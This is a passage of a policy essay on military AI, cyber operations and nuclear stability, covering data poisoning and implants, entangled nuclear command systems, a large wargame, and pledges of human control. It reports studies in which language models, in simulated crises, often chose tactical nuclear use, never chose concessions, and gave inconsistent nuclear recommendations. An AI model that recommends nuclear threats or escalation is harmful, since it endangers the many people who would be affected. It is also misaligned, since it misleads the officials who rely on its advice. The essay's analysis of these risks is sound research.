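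American surveillance has some features of both networks. Schneider finds that its sensors are now spread out, so losing any one matters less than it used to. But data processing has become more centralised, partly because AI works on large, consolidated datasets. An attacker might therefore gain more by disabling the computers behind Maven than by disabling a satellite. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast, Schneider also warns that the risk of data manipulation grows as surveillance networks become more entangled with AI. Dispersing the processing would reduce these dangers, but dispersed networks tend to be less efficient, harder to control or more expensive.

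Deception can add to an attacker's doubts about whether a first strike would find its targets. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, point out that defenders can spoof an attacker's surveillance and poison the data that trains its AI. Perry World House reports a similar argument from Edward Geist, that AI could be a "fog of war machine". Both arguments are mainly about nuclear forces, but an attacker looking for mobile anti-ship missiles on Taiwan would have the same doubts.

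Better warning helps if the defender uses it to disperse aircraft and switch to backups, which raises S without threatening anyone. Trinkunas and Lin think robust AI may help leaders find the real signals in a crisis. In the earlier example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would prevent nine false alarms in ten. Each remaining alarm would be more convincing, though, because the chance of an attack after an alarm would rise from 32 per cent to 83 per cent. A third country that wanted the two rivals to fight would then have more to gain by faking an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, an article in *International Security*, lists corrupted data and spoofing by hostile AI among the limits on using AI to prevent surprise.

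Denial deters only if the attacker believes beforehand that it will work. Russia apparently expected a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the resilience of Ukraine's forces did not deter it. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the damage Ukraine has done since then may make other potential aggressors hesitate.

Schneider's remedy in 2016 was to keep manual procedures and train without data links, even if this made the force somewhat less effective. The CNAS report rated a moderately capable force with low vulnerability as the most stable kind, and described a highly capable force with low vulnerability as impossible with the technology of the time.

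### Weapons that have to stay secret

A state can demonstrate much of its resilience without losing it. For example, it could invite foreign officers to watch a brigade fight for a week with its network switched off. Data poisoning and implants (hidden code that gives an attacker access or control later) work only while the victim doesn't know about them. If a state announced that it had poisoned a rival's targeting model, the rival would replace the model.

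This makes such weapons poor deterrents. If their owner keeps quiet, the rival has no reason to hold back. If the owner only hints at a weapon, the rival may not believe it, because a state without one could drop the same hint. The owner could reveal one implant to prove its skill, but it would lose that implant and probably prompt the rival to search for others. Schneider also cites research by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that cyber operations are cumbersome tools for coercion because ways into a rival's systems are hard to create and maintain.

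Using a cyber weapon is more convincing evidence of a capability than hinting at one. Trinkunas and Lin report that the United States has acknowledged cyber operations in its 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites and against Venezuela in January 2026. China can conclude from this that American hackers are skilled, but it can't tell whether they have compromised a particular Chinese system. That uncertainty might make Chinese leaders more careful, but Schneider notes that uncertainty about one's own vulnerabilities can lead to complacency as well as anxiety, and complacent leaders won't be deterred.

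Secrecy can also make both sides overconfident. Suppose Blue has a backdoor in Red's air defence software and Red has one in Blue's logistics software, and neither knows about the other's. Each might think that its F is +1 when it is really −6. Both would then expect to gain from the same war. If the weapons were visible, each side could take the other's into account. New technology makes this overconfidence worse during what Horowitz calls hype periods, when people overestimate its effectiveness.

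The weapon may also have stopped working. An implant has about a one-in-four chance of surviving six months if each monthly software update has a 20 per cent chance of removing it. A cautious leader who couldn't safely test the implant would give it little weight, but another might want to use it while it probably still worked. Irregular Warfare Initiative warns that attackers who fear that defensive AI will learn their methods may put everything into one massive attack, which would be harder to control than a series of small ones.

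### What wargames and real operations suggest

Cyber operations have rarely led to war so far. Schneider reviews research on large collections of cyber incidents, cyber operations during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. None of it links cyber operations to more violent crises, and in some cases the operations seem to have had a calming effect. This may be because their physical effects are usually limited and temporary, or because people react less emotionally to a hack than to a more visible attack.

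The wargames let researchers study decisions in crises that haven't happened. *The Information Revolution and International Stability* (Schneider, 2018) analysed six years of crisis games to learn how American decision-makers perceive escalation and cyber operations, and Schneider later cited this work as part of the evidence for restraint. But players know that nobody will die, which could make them more reckless than real leaders, or calmer about an attack that would frighten a real government.

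The record of real operations has a larger gap, because it includes no attempt to paralyse a major power's military AI just before a war. Governments may also have chosen mild operations because they wanted to avoid a war. If so, the lack of escalation is weak evidence of how a victim would respond to a severe attack.

When wars have included attacks on networks, governments seem to have decided to fight for other reasons. Russia hacked Viasat as part of an invasion it had already prepared. Iran was much weaker than the United States in 2026, so the paradox suggests that it should have been tempted to strike American communications early. It struck them only after the US campaign had begun, perhaps because it still hoped to avoid a war. Caitlin Talmadge studied the Cold War and found, according to Grauer's summary, that new military technologies rarely created reasons to escalate by themselves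 and more often sped up escalation that had political or military causes.

One possible reason for this restraint is that war between major powers may be so terrible that it hardly matters who strikes first. In the model, if F is −50 and S is −60, the threshold is 0.83. Fragile AI that lowers S by 10 reduces the threshold only to 0.71, whereas the same change halved it in the first example. The incentive to strike first is therefore most dangerous when leaders expect a short, limited war in which the first strike largely decides the outcome. Chinese writing on system destruction warfare, which promises victory through paralysis, may encourage that expectation.

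## Nuclear forces that share the network

A war that both sides want to keep limited can still become nuclear, because some satellites, radars and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Analysts call this overlap entanglement. The shared systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. If an attacker disables a shared satellite to stop the enemy from targeting its ships with conventional missiles, the enemy also loses some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack, and may conclude that one is coming.

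Schneider writes that for most of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch depended on a few satellites that rarely supported conventional operations. Digital sensors can send the same data to many users, so forces increasingly use them for both nuclear and conventional operations and process the data in the same centres. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that the United States has several communications and early-warning systems that serve both. China and Russia may have such systems too but disclose less.

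Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom also has missiles, aircraft or other systems that can deliver either nuclear or conventional warheads. If the missile launcher beside the warehouse is one of them, the software could label it correctly and an officer could still approve the strike without realising that it would destroy part of the enemy's nuclear force.

### How an attack on shared systems could escalate

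Acton defines inadvertent escalation as escalation caused by military operations or threats that nobody intended to be escalatory. One cause is crisis instability, in which a state fears that an enemy is about to disarm it and feels pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Acton thinks such a state would be more likely to use a few weapons, to frighten the enemy into backing down, than to attempt a disarming strike of its own. It might instead only issue threats or disperse its mobile launchers, but that would still make later nuclear use more likely.

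A state that doesn't fear being disarmed can still misinterpret a warning. Suppose that during a war with Russia, the United States wrongly concluded that its early-warning system was under cyberattack. It might think Moscow was trying to weaken American missile defences, which use early-warning data, before a nuclear strike. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly kept open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on NC3.

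Using a nuclear warning satellite for conventional missions too can make an attack on it more likely, but also much weaker evidence that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a conventional war there is a 2 per cent chance that the enemy is preparing such a strike, and that an enemy preparing one would disable the satellite 90 per cent of the time. If the satellite also guides conventional missiles, an enemy with no nuclear plans might attack it 60 per cent of the time. It would then be attacked in about 61 per cent of such wars, and losing it would raise the probability that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike only from 2 per cent to 3. If the satellite only warns of nuclear attack, an enemy with no nuclear plans might hit it 2 per cent of the time, perhaps by mistake. It would then be attacked in about 4 per cent of such wars, but losing it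 would raise the probability to 48 per cent. The smaller increase for the shared satellite is reassuring only if leaders reason this carefully during a war, and even those who do will have lost part of their warning system.

Cyber operations make mistakes more likely. As in a conventional crisis, the victim may misread spying as an attack. Software aimed at a conventional network may spread by accident to a nuclear one. The victim may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. A government that found poisoned data in a model used by both its conventional and its nuclear staff could face all these problems at once.

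A false alarm about missiles ends when no missiles arrive, but suspicion of a cyberattack is harder to dispel, because a skilful one might produce no symptoms until a launch order failed. Acton points out that a government could therefore believe it was under attack with no evidence except the enemy's reputation, or blame hackers for a part that had worn out. The same fear could lead it to loosen its controls in peacetime by removing the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, or by authorising lower-ranking officers in advance to launch them (predelegation). Those officers could then mistake a broken communications link for an attack.

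Such an attack might not work very well. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear forces fanciful and thinks an attacker could at best hope for a "pause button", since nuclear-armed states probably have several command systems and could improvise others. Russian experts disagree publicly about how exposed Russia is. But the argument depends on what the victim believes, which researchers can partly test.

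### A wargame with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test whether fear of being hacked leads people to use nuclear weapons first. Over about two years, 580 people played in 115 teams. About 71 per cent were American and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

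Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Teams chose from a list of 16 actions and wrote a plan for each scenario. They had no live opponent and never learned how their plans turned out, so every team faced the same situation.

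The researchers randomly varied whether each team had an exploit and whether it had a vulnerability. An exploit was a way of hacking the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour could do the same to the team.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (scenario 1) | Used the exploit (scenario 1) | Used the exploit (scenario 2) | Used nuclear weapons (scenario 2) |
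|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used them in the second, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent is a difference of about three teams. The gap between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. If the nine teams had been spread at random across the groups, the chance of all nine having an exploit would be well under 1 per cent.

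Fear of being hacked made many teams more restrained with nuclear weapons, the opposite of what many scholars expected. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second reported this effect. Some doubted that their weapons would work. In the previous section's model of first strikes, a vulnerability lowers S, the value of being struck first, and an exploit raises F, the value of striking first. The players responded much more to the exploit than to the vulnerability.

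The exploit also encouraged other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, which strategists call counterforce. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign. Twenty relied on hacking, 19 combined it with other methods such as air strikes, and only four planned not to use hacking.

The vulnerability also posed a slower danger, because many teams responded to it with predelegation or automation. One team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, so a hack alone could have started a nuclear war. The team planned to tell the neighbour about this policy.

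Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence in cyber weapons. But their instructions gave the exploit a high probability of success, so teams that relied on it were partly believing what they had been told. Better evidence of overconfidence is that slightly more than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. If it hadn't changed the plans, they could have concluded that a weaker one wouldn't either. But it did, so the game can't show what players would do with a weaker exploit.

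### When separating the networks helps

In 2026 Schneider reassessed these dangers by looking at the network's structure, and distinguished three kinds of nuclear use. Deliberate use is part of a strategy, inadvertent use grows out of a conventional war, and accidental use happens without anyone choosing it. Schneider expects each to be most likely in a different kind of network.

| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes and routes |
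|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent use most likely | Accidental use most likely |
| Separate from conventional forces | Deliberate use most likely | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Network theory predicts that giving nuclear forces their own network, the obvious remedy for entanglement, could make matters worse if that network had only a few hubs. An attacker would know exactly what it was hitting and could expect the whole network to fail. A state would therefore have to spread the network out as well as separate it. No crisis has tested these predictions.

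Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind. Disabling a command centre is very difficult, but false data in one that merges many reports could make its staff doubt everything on their screens. The more complex the software, the harder it is to tell which reports are still reliable. If nuclear forces were already on alert and officers had predelegated authority, that confusion could lead to an accidental launch.

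Distrust isn't always harmful. In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed incoming American missiles, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. An officer who distrusts a system that shows no attack is more worrying, because nothing on the screen can reassure them.

### Which states would take risks with AI

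Some states might gain more than others from handing part of Petrov's job to software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that the difference depends mainly on how confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the weapons that could retaliate after an attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate can wait when a warning is unclear, so it has little reason to accept a faster but less reliable system. A state that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first few minutes may want software that detects an attack sooner, or even launches automatically.

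American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system, which fits the argument. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, and Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation tempting. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which by most accounts would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. The wargame also offers some support for the argument, since players who learned that their NC3 was vulnerable often turned to automation or predelegation.

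Other explanations fit the same cases. Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal, so doubts about its ability to retaliate may not explain its choices. Horowitz suggests that Russia's weaker conventional forces make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Autocratic leaders who distrust their officers may also want fewer people between themselves and a launch.

If AI made it possible to track mobile launchers and submarines continuously, a state that now feels secure might start to take risks. Horowitz doubts that such tracking is close. An attacker would have to follow every launcher in a large country at once, pass the positions to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved, while the defender tried to hide them.

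Horowitz also expects people to trust military AI more than it deserves at first, which encourages automation bias. After accidents and disappointments, he expects them to trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust should come to match how well it works. Leading Union generals showed a similar undertrust during the American Civil War, when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loaders were already a mature technology. In nuclear warning, early overtrust could lead officers to believe a false alarm, while later undertrust could lead them to ignore good evidence that an alarm was false. Horowitz adds that a little too much doubt might be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

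The last stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. There are no recordings of real attacks, so developers have to train the software on simulated ones, and officers have no real ones to learn from. Officers can find out how often the system raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss an attack. Replacing the model every few months would also make some of their experience out of date. Horowitz calls the three-stage pattern notional and acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear stability.

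AI could influence a nuclear decision even if a state kept it out of NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI in ordinary military and intelligence systems can give leaders false confidence in what they know. Suppose image-recognition software like Maven's counts 12 launchers leaving their base when only four left, and a language model summarises this as a general dispersal. An analyst puts the summary into a report on the enemy's intentions, and the report reaches the president's advisers without any mention of AI.

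Shanahan, a US general, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many others feed into them or could. In 2025 there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. But in March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making, with people still responsible. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

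This makes Horowitz's argument less reassuring. A strong second-strike force gives leaders a reason to refuse a risky nuclear system, but the officers who adopt targeting software are thinking about conventional targets and may never consider whether it creates a nuclear risk. A strong second-strike force would still help later, because leaders who are sure they could retaliate have more time to find out that the count of 12 was wrong. Shanahan describes a plausible danger rather than a known case, and other sources might well expose such an error before it reached a president.

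### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 looked at what language models choose in simulated nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

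Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when simulated accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

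Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have made it look far more restrained than it was. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The game's design may also explain some of the violence. The models were competing for territory, every game had a winner, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Two games ended in a knockout by nuclear strike on the last possible turn, which a real government would hardly regard as winning. The sample was also small. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent rate of all-out war means two games.

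Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used far more questions, and much simpler ones. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Varying the country and the wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. The researchers gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force.

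The share of responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Both models are Chinese, so the variation isn't simply a matter of country of origin. Nearly all of these responses recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

Many answers changed when the researchers repeated the question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A headquarters that asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be different.

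The share of nuclear answers also varied by country, averaging 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. The difference may not be bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. False reports that make a crisis look existential might have a similar effect, though the study didn't test this.

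The two studies' results seem to conflict on how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because Payne's games gave models many chances to use them. A model that chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games, about the average length of Payne's games. That is still far below 64 to 86 per cent, so competition with another model, or the way the game was set up, probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

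Neither study shows how a state would behave. Governments have laws, allies and officials who argue with one another, and their leaders would face the consequences. The benchmark had no human answers for comparison, used only English, and left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. By December 2026, developers had released newer models than either study tested. The results are more useful as a warning about using language models for advice. A staff that uses one to draft options may find nuclear threats among them more often than it expects, and Jensen and colleagues worry that this could help make such threats seem normal.

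### Promises to keep people in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The best-known commitment, made by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, isn't legally binding.

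In 2022 the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise in a paper submitted to the United Nations that year, but didn't mention AI. An early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI also included such language, but Shanahan notes that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

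These promises mainly rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They don't keep AI out of the intelligence, warning and planning that lead up to a decision. Even the American wording about "informing" a president requires a person to take part but doesn't require that person to know which parts of a report came from AI. A state could predelegate launch authority to dozens of officers and still say truthfully that people were in control. Other governments have no reliable way to check any of this.

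Horowitz suggests a shared commitment to human control of launch decisions that would also cover automatic retaliation systems. States confident in their ability to retaliate would give up little by signing. States that doubt their ability would be the least willing to sign, and they are also the most likely to want such a system.

None of these promises stops one state from hacking another's NC3. Acton proposes that nuclear-armed states agree not to do so, or at least assure each other that only a head of state or government can authorise it. Nobody could verify such an agreement in the usual way, but a state that broke it would risk discovery and retaliation in kind. A modest precedent is the 2015 agreement between China and the United States not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Three years later, an American intelligence agency found less Chinese cyber activity than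 before the agreement.

Shared systems would be the hardest part to negotiate. If the ban left them out, an attack on a conventional force could still blind a nuclear one. If it included them, it would protect many of the satellites and links that conventional forces depend on, and Chinese officers would have to give up some of the targets that their doctrine puts first.
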